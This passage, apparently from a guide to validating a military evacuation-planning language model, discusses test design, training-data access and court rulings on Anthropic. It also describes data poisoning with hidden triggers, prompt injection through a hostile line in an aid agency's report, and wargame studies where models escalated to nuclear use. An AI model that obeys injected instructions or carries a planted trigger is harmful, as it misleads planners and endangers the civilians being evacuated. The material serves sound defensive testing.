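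An evacuation assistant is much less likely to break into anything than a model that testers have told to attack. A leak is more plausible. For example, if the route calculator fetches its maps from a commercial website, the site's owner could see which roads the headquarters is considering, hours before the first bus leaves.

### What testers can see of the training

Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to give testers the training data, the metadata that describes it and the model's technical specifications. Testers also help to write contracts, which should provide access to the developer's computing environment, the validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and its training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results. Manual 5000.102 has a shorter list for simulations. Contracts should provide the simulation tools, their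 results, reports on earlier verification and validation, the contractor's test data and access to the contractor's experts. The list does not explicitly include training data.

Because Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, the headquarters can use the manual's list only as a template for contract terms. Commercial suppliers usually offer far less than the list covers, typically access to the model, a document about its tests and known limits, and terms of use. Most leading American suppliers keep their weights secret, and even companies that publish weights rarely publish the training data. The Department has not settled how much to demand from suppliers, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the Department's strategies for acquiring rights in AI systems conflicted.

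The Department already evaluates models without repeating the supplier's training. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the Department test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that mimic real applications and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this evaluation.

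A tester without access to a model's training can still measure how often one fixed version makes critical errors on cases like those in the intended use, because the statistics don't depend on how the model works inside. But she cannot reproduce the supplier's performance figures, explain why an error occurred, or rule out that the model saw her test questions in training. She also has little basis for predicting how the model will handle reports unlike any she has tried.

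Full access might help less than the manual's lists suggest. The lists suit supervised learning, where a team could look through 50,000 labelled photographs of tanks and trucks in a few weeks. If a language model were trained on 10 trillion words, one person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 76,000 years to read them all. But software can search that much text for test questions or for documents about the city. A supplier could run such searches for the tester without handing over the data, which would be a more realistic request than asking for the data itself.

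### Planted data and hostile reports

An enemy may interfere with the assistant during training or use. One method is data poisoning, which means manipulating the data that developers use to train or test a model. For example, someone might plant documents on public websites so that a model trained on them behaves normally until a certain phrase appears, then gives bad advice. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find this, because a three-word trigger from a vocabulary of ten thousand words could be any of 10^12 sequences. The assistant could pass several hundred trials without the trigger appearing.

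Manual 5000.101 lists differential testing, a method that may help. Testers compare the outputs of similar systems and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. The headquarters could give the same reports to a second supplier's model and have an officer look into any disagreement about a road or bridge. A trigger planted by an insider at one company would probably not affect the other company's model. But if both companies trained on the same poisoned web page, the two models might give the same bad advice.

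Hostile text in an incoming report is easier to arrange, since it doesn't require access to anyone's training data. A militia sympathiser at an aid agency could add a line to a situation report instructing any software that reads it to avoid the coast road. An officer would see that the line was odd, but a model might follow it, because it receives its instructions and the reports as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to ignore orders inside documents, but the training doesn't always work. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. It differs from a false report that the coast road is blocked, which could fool an officer as well.

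Testers can add hostile lines to some of the test reports and see whether the drafts change. They should assume that a few of these lines will work, and limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only read reports and write drafts can at worst produce a bad draft, while one that can also send email could pass the whole plan to the militia.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a security policy for all the Department's AI. The policy must address prompt injection, tampering with models, data leaks, supply chain attacks and serialization attacks, in which someone hides code in a model's file so that it runs when a server loads the model. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report on the Department's security practices was due to the armed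 services committees by 31 August 2026, but the section does not require anyone to publish it.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary to write a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and theft, and then to make companies that develop or host AI for the Department follow it. The strictest requirements should resemble those for national security systems, but the Secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section protects weights, training data and training methods but gives testers no right to inspect them. A supplier could even cite its security duties to refuse an inspection.

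### The supplier as a security risk

Checksums and hostile test reports don't address the risk from the supplier, which makes the model and could in principle build something harmful into it. Two federal courts considered that risk in 2026, after a dispute between the Department and Anthropic over contract terms.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Hegseth replied that other suppliers had not raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Department. Anthropic refused the Department's terms on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk.

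Under Secretary Emil Michael made the technical case. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. It found that once the Department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model cannot change on its own, and Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one. By then the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining dispute was whether the government could trust the company. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it,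 and that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

A separate designation rested on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have no kill switch. But it reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when training each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". It held that, under this law, a supplier's power to manipulate a product to deny its function is a risk even if the supplier's motives are noble. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate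 subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) that, at the hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested the main issue was trust and spoke of a real prospect of new red lines. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, calls the appeals ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of uncertainty for contractors.

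On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court rehears the case, the September ruling stands.

The two courts' technical findings are compatible. Anthropic cannot change the version that the Department is running, and a checksum can confirm that it hasn't changed, but Anthropic decides what goes into the next one. The Department can test the next version before using it, and the California court noted that the government never explained in its record why such testing would miss drift or hidden biases. Testing should catch drift and ordinary bias reasonably well but not a deliberately hidden trigger, so a buyer has to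 rely partly on its judgment of the supplier. This is true of every supplier whose models are on GenAI.mil, and an engineer verifying the evacuation assistant would run the same checks whoever made the model.

The dispute also showed that a headquarters can suddenly lose the system it has verified. In March the Department's Chief Information Officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. An assistant built on Claude would have needed a different model, and therefore a new configuration with no test results. A headquarters that cannot be without a tested system could record and test a second configuration, using another supplier's model, from the start, although this would nearly double the work of reading and scoring drafts.

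## Choosing what to validate the answers against

An engineer who has simulated a radar can point the real radar at an aircraft and compare its output with the simulation's. The headquarters has fixed its evacuation assistant's configuration and checked the parts, but it has no known correct plan to compare the assistant's drafts with, because no one has evacuated the city. It needs another referent, or standard of comparison.

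The five main candidates are doctrine, expert judgment, historical cases, records of human players, and an already accredited simulation. Each suits some claims in a plan and fails on others in fairly predictable ways.

### Where each referent fails

Doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate, is easy to use because it is already written and approved. If the evacuation handbook requires a medical team at every assembly point, a reviewer can count the teams. But a plan can follow every line of the handbook and still send buses down a road that floods at high tide. Doctrine is a worse guide to how an enemy will act, because governments write some of it to impress their adversaries. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay for the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that states' public statements systematically overstate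 their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

Experts can judge matters that no rule covers, such as whether a plan leaves enough slack for a late ship. But they disagree with one another, and fluent writing may impress them more than it should.

Historical cases include delays that nobody planned for, such as the time it takes to load frightened people onto a bus. But they record the result of only the plan that was carried out, so they cannot show whether the plan the commander rejected would have saved more people.

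Records of human players in wargames show what people decide under pressure, and an organiser can put many teams through the same crisis. But the players are rarely the people they represent. When American officers play a Chinese general, for example, their decisions show how they imagine such a general would act. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, write that games give players a strong bias towards action that is contrary to reality. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons.

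An accredited simulation can run a plan thousands of times and produce a numerical result. But its errors become errors in the referent, and its accreditation covers only one use. For example, a movement simulation accredited for armoured brigades probably doesn't account for a family in an evacuation that refuses to board without a missing child.

### The precedent of simulated people

The Department of Defense faced this problem long before language models, because its simulations contain tank crews, pilots and commanders. It calls models of these people human behaviour representations. Its VV&A Recommended Practices Guide, introduced in the department's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), is the nearest precedent for validating a simulated adversary. Under the guide, a validator compares the model's behaviour with its requirements and with a referent in four phases of development, starting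 with the model's conception. A headquarters buys a commercial language model after most of the development is over, so it can do little except compare the finished model's behaviour with the requirements and the referent.

The older models were also narrower. In 1998, the National Academies' *Methodological Issues and Approaches* described the field as far from having a general-purpose cognitive model useful in any simulation, and advised developers to tailor models to their users' needs. A language model can now be used in almost any simulation, which makes it easy to skip the tailoring.

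Finding the right experts is hard too. *Best Practices for DoD Model Validation*, which draws on models of irregular warfare, argues that representing how fighters and local people interact requires expertise from several social sciences. In an evacuation, for example, a retired brigade commander may be well qualified to judge the bus schedule but know little about why a neighbourhood would refuse to leave.

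In 2005, four years after the guide, Campbell and Bolton reported wide agreement that the military must validate models of human behaviour, but much less agreement on what evidence is enough. Without agreement on evidence, the field was unlikely to have an accepted way to resolve a disagreement between two experts. A headquarters should therefore write its own rule for resolving such disagreements before the experts see any drafts.

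The rule should start by measuring the disagreement. Suppose two planners read 100 drafts and each calls 80 of them useful. They agree on 84 drafts, which sounds high, but two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this using the observed agreement p_o and the chance agreement p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

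The planners' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so the headquarters should find out what the planners mean by "useful" before it concludes that the assistant is not useful.

Voting is reasonable for matters of judgment but not for facts. If one planner notices that the northern bridge cannot carry a coach and two others miss this, the reviewers should check the register instead of counting votes. It helps to have experts do the task as well as give opinions. They can work from the same reports as the assistant, and a reviewer can then compare the plans. If two experts' plans differ from each other as much as they differ from the assistant's, the assistant's difference from them is not by itself evidence of an error.

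### Material the model has already read

Manual 5000.102, the Department of Defense's rules for accrediting simulations used in operational tests, forbids validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it. For example, an engineer might adjust the drag table in a missile simulation until it reproduces ten test firings. Matching those ten shows only that she adjusted it well, so she needs an eleventh firing to validate the model. The reason for the rule applies to any model, although the manual does not bind a planning staff.

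An engineer knows which test firings she used to build her model, but a headquarters seldom knows what a commercial language model was trained on. It is safest to assume that the training data covered everything published, including doctrine, after-action reports and histories of the evacuations of Saigon and Kabul. If the model produces a sensible plan for Kabul in 2021, it may have worked out the plan or reproduced it from that data. The same uncertainty applies to high scores on questions about doctrine.

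In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the language model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A tester using real history as the referent would have marked that decision correct, even though the model was only remembering what France did.

The ban on validating a model with data used to fit it also applies to the headquarters' own development work. The developers probably reached version 14 of the assistant's instructions by running trial reports, reading the drafts and rewriting the instructions. Those trial reports helped to fit the assistant, even though no weights changed, so the reviewers cannot reuse them for validation. Someone outside the development team has to hold back a separate set of reports.

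Newly written scenarios solve most of this problem. A scenario writer can keep the real city's road map but invent the week's events, such as which bridge collapsed, when the port closed and which aid agency reported the wrong number of buses. The model cannot have read about these events, because the writer invented them after it was trained. The writer also knows everything that is true in her scenario, so she can write a complete answer key, which is never available for real events.

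Changing the names in a historical case isn't enough, because a model may still recognise the pattern. League and Dawson propose starting with a scenario that matches the historical record exactly, then departing from it step by step to find where a model stops repeating that record. The headquarters could do the same with a well-known evacuation, for example by closing the airport everyone used.

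New scenarios also stop being a fair test once the developers have seen where the assistant failed on them and rewritten its instructions. Those scenarios are then fitting data, and the writer has to produce more for the next version. She must keep the new ones off public websites and out of commercial chatbots whose suppliers may train on what users type. The reports she writes are also likely to be tidier than real ones, so she should include the kinds of spelling mistakes, gaps and contradictions that real reports contain.

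Invented events are still not live data. Where live data are missing, Manual 5000.102 suggests other sources of information, including expert review, comparison with a more detailed model, and sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see how much the output changes). It also warns that the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions. For the assistant, those conditions might include a chemical attack during the evacuation, if nobody at the headquarters knows how drivers and crowds would behave.

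### Language models and people in crisis games

The most direct referent for a simulated adversary is a record of people playing the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old, simulated whole teams of six in the same game, 80 times for each configuration.

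The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o, the newest model, on 9. A match means that the human and simulated teams did not differ statistically significantly in how often they chose an action. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could still count as a match if roughly half the teams chose the action, so even 16 matches are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear.

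The simulated players differed from the human players more clearly in their discussions than in their choices. In an earlier version of the study, with 107 experts, Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when they were told to debate. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's actions. A tester comparing only the overall pattern of moves could have missed this, so a good record of human players should include their arguments.

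The results also changed when the models simulated a discussion before deciding, a setting with no obvious connection to strategy. Their choices became more aggressive, which was closer to how the human teams behaved, but they also chose more actions in total, which was less like the human teams. "Behaves like a person" is therefore too vague to be an acceptance criterion, and the headquarters has to name the behaviour it will measure. Current models probably argue more convincingly, but the GPT-4o result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model acts more like a human team.

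In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models, without human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action that didn't have to match it. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

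Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and in two other games a random accident built into the rules turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

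GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest escalation per game rose from 175 without deadlines to 900 with them. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. A tester who had watched only the games without deadlines would still have badly misjudged how the model behaved in the games with them.

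### Data about models or about people

Panda and Reddie object that games between language models yield data about the models, not about the people who would fight a war. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgment, so calling a contest between models a wargame is a category error. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, and models have much less to read about how to accept defeat.

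League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal more about models than about people, but they doubt that the training texts explain the escalation. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The models avoided war in the first version of the game and again in a second, where Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each of the three versions only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. Their models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

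The objection is decisive when a model stands in for a human enemy. If a headquarters wants to know what the militia will do, ten thousand games between copies of one model cannot replace evidence about the militia. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where the answer is precise but wrong no matter how often he weighs it. Manual 5000.102 likewise says that more samples reduce random error but leave systematic error unchanged.

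That argument is much weaker when the model itself will advise the staff. A commander who intends to consult a language model in a crisis needs to know whether a deadline makes its advice more aggressive, and games between models can help show this. The results describe the tested model under the tested rules. To validate the same model as a stand-in for a foreign leader, the Defense Intelligence Agency would need evidence from outside the model, such as records of that leader's past decisions or games played by people who know him well.

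### Matching history and answering what-if questions

Past decisions and events are also a weak referent for the what-if questions that planners need answered, even when the model's training data contained no account of them. A model can reproduce everything that happened and still be wrong about, for example, how long the evacuation would take if the buses used the southern bridge.

A simulation can reproduce past outcomes perfectly and still give wrong answers about what would happen under different conditions. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) showed this with simulation programs written by language models. One program simulated a loan office where every applicant in the records took exactly one day to fill in a form. It reproduced the recorded outcomes perfectly, but it assumed one day for everybody instead of using the times in the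 records. When it was asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, it still assumed one day, so the time it predicted was a day too late.

The study covered loans, pharmacies, manufacturing and IT operations. Programs written by two Claude models gave 6,352 answers to what-if questions, and 277 were wrong. Checking each program against historical records missed 207 of the wrong answers. Tests aimed at the particular change in the question missed 5, but they also rejected 430 of the 6,075 correct answers. Most of the errors (195) involved changes to the probabilities of a case taking each route, which had never varied in the records.

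Nearly all the benefit came from one of the three program-writing platforms, and the programs from another made no errors. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude models helped to write the reference answers, so checking the programs against those answers would not reveal a misreading they shared. The figures are weak evidence of error rates in military simulations, but the loan office example proves that matching history doesn't guarantee a correct answer about a change.

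Their tests are useful because they don't require a known right answer. The tester changes an input and checks that the output changes if it should and otherwise stays the same. For the evacuation assistant, she could add a report that the southern bridge has closed and check that no draft still uses it. She could then report that a bridge on the far side of the city, which no route uses, has closed. This second closure should have no effect, but because the assistant's drafts vary even when the input doesn't, she would need several runs before and after the change to check.

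### Experts reading a plan and a simulator running it

Experts can directly compare texts written by people and machines. In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), a study in the Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation, Meerveld and colleagues asked wargaming experts to do this for tasks in preparing and running a wargame. On every task where a comparison was possible, the language model's text matched or surpassed the human text.

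This is good evidence that language models can help write wargame materials, which is what Meerveld and colleagues set out to test. The finding should not be extended to plans. A scenario briefing is good enough if the players find it clear and believable, but a plan can meet that standard and still fail when it is carried out.

A simulator can find some of those failures. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Zhengzhou University in China and partner institutions used language models to draft air-strike plans and a two-dimensional simulator to fly them against air defences. They compared how a language model, human experts and the simulator ranked seven of the plans. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were swapped. The language model, which judged the plans as text, placed four of the seven differently from the simulator. One plan that it ranked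 fourth came sixth in the simulator, where the opponent anticipated the attack and the aircraft flew into its fire.

Seven plans are too few to establish how good any of the judges is, and treating the simulator as correct assumes that it resembles real combat. The success rate also depends heavily on the simulated opponent. Plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro for the easier scenario succeeded in every run against an opponent controlled by a general-purpose language model, in 59% of runs against a simple baseline opponent, and in 48% against a model trained to predict where aircraft would go.

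Huang and colleagues trained that last opponent on data from the same simulator in which it then fought, which makes it harder to beat there but not necessarily more realistic. If the simulator exaggerates a missile's range, the opponent learns to exploit the extra range, planners learn to avoid it, and scores improve without anyone learning more about real missiles. Comparing the simulator with live firings would expose the error, which further simulator runs would repeat.

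Validation is more circular when a language model also writes the simulation's inputs. The GenWar Lab at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) uses language models to support wargames and tabletop exercises, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. In its earlier AFSIM trial, APL had a language model both write the inputs and interpret the output.

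Suppose the same arrangement tests an evacuation plan, and the language model uses the wrong weight for a full coach, 12 tonnes instead of 18. It drafts a plan that sends coaches over the northern bridge, which has a 15-tonne limit, and enters 12 tonnes in the scenario file. The simulation runs correctly and shows every coach crossing safely. This result doesn't independently confirm the plan, because the simulation used the weight the model entered.

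To avoid circular validation, the facts that decide whether the plan works have to come from a source other than the language model. An officer could enter vehicle weights and bridge limits from the registers before the model drafts anything, and a second officer could read the raw results. The staff should also run a plan they know must fail, such as one that sends coaches over the weak bridge, because if the simulation passes it, the inputs are wrong.

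### Referents for the evacuation assistant

A one-page draft contains several kinds of claim, so the headquarters should choose a referent for each kind. It does not need to simulate the militia, because the statement of intended use excludes predictions about armed groups.

| Part of the draft | Referent | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cited facts, such as a closed bridge | The reports in a newly written scenario | Invented reports are tidier than real ones |
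| Compliance with constraints, such as the 72-hour limit | The chief planner's list and the current registers | Reviewers read a vague constraint differently |
| Travel and loading times | The staff's movement tables, checked against timed bus runs | A trial on a quiet day understates delays |
| Choice of options | Three experienced planners who first draft their own | Planners with the same training overlook the same route |
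| Traffic on the chosen routes | A conventional simulation accredited for civilian traffic, with inputs that officers entered | The simulation assumes that drivers follow instructions |

The first two rows cover critical errors, which the headquarters has limited to 5% of drafts. Reviewers can settle most of these cases by pointing to a line in a report, a constraint or a register, so they should rarely disagree. When they disagree, a third reviewer should check the same documents and record the reason for her decision.

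The fourth row covers usefulness. If two planners propose the river in their own drafts and the assistant never does, the reviewers have found a missing option. Each planner should then judge the drafts alone, without knowing which came from the assistant, and the majority can decide whether an option is worth developing. The headquarters should report kappa alongside the result.

Past evacuations are more useful as source material than as an answer key. The scenario writer can take loading times, breakdown rates and typical misunderstandings from them, and the planners can check whether a draft repeats a known mistake. Scoring the assistant on how closely it matches an earlier commander's decisions would reward it for reciting the historical record, and that commander may have chosen badly.

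The test for critical errors compares a draft with the reports, so it can miss errors in the reports themselves. If an aid agency writes that the pier is open when it has collapsed, a draft that sends 300 people there cites its source correctly, and the test finds no critical error. The scenario writer knows that the pier has collapsed, so she can help close this gap by planting some false reports, contradicting a few of them elsewhere, and counting how often the assistant flags the conflict. Neither the assistant nor an officer drafting by hand could detect a false report that nothing contradicts. The headquarters should count those cases separately, because the remedy is to send someone to inspect the site.

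## Designing the tests and counting the trials

The headquarters has a scenario writer who can invent a week of fighting, and reviewers who can check a draft plan against the reports it is based on. It now has to decide which scenarios she should write and how many. The scenarios need to be hard, because almost any assistant could pass two hundred easy ones. She also needs to write enough of them, because a poor assistant could pass ten hard ones by luck.

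### What to vary

In Manual 5000.102, the Department of Defense asks planners to name the response variables (what they will measure) and the factors (the conditions they will vary). For a missile simulation, the response might be flight time and the factors the target's speed, altitude and distance. Planners must also describe any important condition they hold fixed, list the test points, and show how much of the operational envelope (the range of conditions in which the system should work) their live data will cover. They justify the number of trials with a method such as power analysis, which finds the smallest sample that keeps the risks of passing a bad system and failing a good one acceptably low.

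The manual suggests space-filling designs, which spread the test points evenly over the envelope. These designs work for speed and altitude, but not for the wording of a constraint, which has no scale. The planners can instead choose a few factors for the evacuation assistant and give each two levels.

Five factors seem worth varying: the number of reports, their quality, contradictions between them, the time allowed for the evacuation, and the wording of the chief planner's constraints. Contradictions may matter most. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on tactical decisions from real conflicts. The best model's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when they removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of it with conflicting reports. Payne's nuclear games give weaker evidence that deadlines matter too.

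Five factors with two levels each make 32 combinations (2^5). The first six rows below include every pair of levels at least once, and the seventh adds the worst case.

| Row | Reports | Contradictions | Number of reports | Time allowed | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tidy | None | 10 | 72 hours | Full sentences |
| 2 | Messy | None | 10 | 36 hours | Terse notes |
| 3 | Messy | Some | 10 | 72 hours | Terse notes |
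| 4 | Messy | Some | 40 | 72 hours | Full sentences |
| 5 | Tidy | Some | 40 | 36 hours | Full sentences |
| 6 | Tidy | None | 40 | 36 hours | Terse notes |
| 7 | Messy | Some | 40 | 36 hours | Terse notes |

Testing pairs of conditions matters because some faults appear only when two conditions coincide. For example, an assistant might notice a contradiction among ten reports but miss it among forty, so the table includes both cases. The table does not cover every combination of three conditions. None of the first six rows combines messy reports, a bundle of forty and a 36-hour limit. The seventh row does, because all three would probably occur together on the worst night of a real evacuation.

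Each row specifies a combination of factors, and the writer invents new events every time she uses it. If most of the errors come from row 4, the testers still won't know which factor caused them. They can find out by changing one factor at a time, for example by tidying the same reports and running them again.

The plan should also state which conditions stay the same in every scenario. Here, all the scenarios are in English, concern one city and assume that reports keep arriving. If the militia jams the radios and only three reports get through, the test results no longer apply.

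### From 59 scenarios to 124

The criterion requires 95% confidence that at most 5% of drafts contain a critical error. Each run produces three drafts from the same reports. The reviewers score one of them, chosen at random, so that each scenario contributes one result.

Suppose that the assistant's true error rate is exactly 5%. The chance that one draft is clean is 0.95, and the chance that n drafts in a row are clean is 0.95^n. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5%, so that an assistant this bad would rarely pass. If they allow no critical errors at all, the number of scenarios is:

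n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − error rate) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

They therefore need 59 scenarios. A 1% limit would take 299.

A good assistant can easily fail a test that allows no errors. An assistant with a true error rate of 1%, one-fifth of the maximum the criterion allows, would pass a 59-scenario test only 55% of the time. Allowing one or two errors makes the test fairer but requires more scenarios.

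| Critical errors allowed | Scenarios needed for the 5% criterion | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |

An assistant with a true error rate of 3% meets the criterion but would fail the longest of these tests almost three times out of four. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a test of roughly 600 scenarios with about 20 errors allowed. A developer who wants to pass with 124 scenarios has to aim for an error rate of about 1%.

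For the evacuation assistant, 124 scenarios with two errors allowed seems sensible. Rounding up to 126 gives 18 scenarios for each row of the design. Checking and annotating them would take one person 9 to 16 weeks at the pace of Li and colleagues, who spent three to five hours on each of their historical scenarios. At the same pace, 600 scenarios would take about a year or more.

The headquarters has to fix both numbers before the test starts, and it needs a rule about retakes. An assistant with a true error rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing each test. If its developers make trivial changes and try again with new scenarios, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10). An assistant that fails should retake the test only after its developers have found and fixed a cause.

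### Running the same scenario again

Repeated runs of a scenario share the same reports, so they are likely to repeat the same errors. If two reports spell a district's name differently and this misleads the assistant once, it will probably mislead it again. A scenario takes hours to write and minutes to run, so writing 40 and running each one ten times would produce 400 drafts for a third of the writing, but the repeats would add less evidence than new scenarios would.

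Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if an error in one run does not make an error in the next any likelier, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. When testers run k scenarios m times each, the results are worth this many independent trials:

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 40 scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 400 runs provide as much information as 400 / 5.5, or about 73, independent runs. Extra runs of the same scenarios hardly help, because as the number of runs per scenario (m) grows, this figure approaches the number of scenarios divided by the correlation (k/ρ), which is 80 here. Even a million runs of these 40 scenarios would provide less information than one run each of 124 scenarios.

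Ignoring the correlation can change whether the assistant passes. Suppose the testers find 12 critical errors in the 400 runs, a rate of 3%. If they treat the runs as independent, the upper confidence limit is just under 5% and the assistant passes. If they treat them as 73 trials with the same error rate, the limit is above 8% and it fails. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers would have to estimate the real value from repeated runs.

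Repeated runs of the same scenario can still show whether the assistant's errors vary from run to run or recur every time. If it invents a pier in one run out of ten, an officer who runs it twice and compares the drafts will usually notice, but comparing drafts won't help if it invents the same pier every time. The testers could run 20 of the scenarios five times each to see which kind of error is more common, and leave the extra runs out of the pass mark.

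Scenarios can also be too similar. If the writer makes 18 versions of one story by changing only the names of the bridges, they count as far fewer than 18 independent trials.

### What the 95% assumes

The confidence figure accounts only for the chance that the sampled scenarios were easier than the population they came from. It assumes that the testers drew the scenarios at random from all the evacuations in which the staff might use the assistant. But nobody has a list of those evacuations. The writer invents her scenarios, and the design deliberately includes more hard cases than the staff would usually meet.

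The mix of cases can decide whether the assistant passes. Suppose it makes critical errors in 2% of drafts when the reports agree and in 12% when they conflict. The reports conflict in four of the seven rows, so its average error rate on the test is 7.7%, and it will very probably fail. If the reports conflict in only one bundle in five in real use, its error rate there is 4%, which meets the criterion.

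The headquarters could weight the results by how common it expects each condition to be, but those weights would be guesses, and changes in the fighting could quickly make them wrong. The headquarters could also require the assistant to pass each row separately, but even with no errors allowed that would take 413 scenarios (7 × 59). An unweighted count seems the best compromise. It makes the test harder than ordinary use, but reports are most likely to conflict when the fighting is worst and civilians most need a sound plan. The testers should publish the errors for each row next to the total, so that the accreditation authority can see where they occurred.

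Using several writers would help, because an assistant might happen to do well on scenarios that reflect one writer's habits. The writers could also draw events at random from the logs of past exercises instead of choosing them. Even then, the result would apply only to scenarios written to these seven recipes, and the assistant's reliability on other scenarios would need separate study.

### Three military benchmarks

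Researchers have already written military test questions and scenarios, and a commander could have a model's score on some of them within a day.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Language models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked that each answer followed from its source. Among the 20 models in the results table, average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The top nine models are within 1.5 points of each other, and each average has a margin of error of about 2 points, so their order probably means little.

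One multiple-choice question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct rule, that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, is one of the options, so the model only has to recognise it. When drafting a plan, a model has to identify without prompting that the rule applies.

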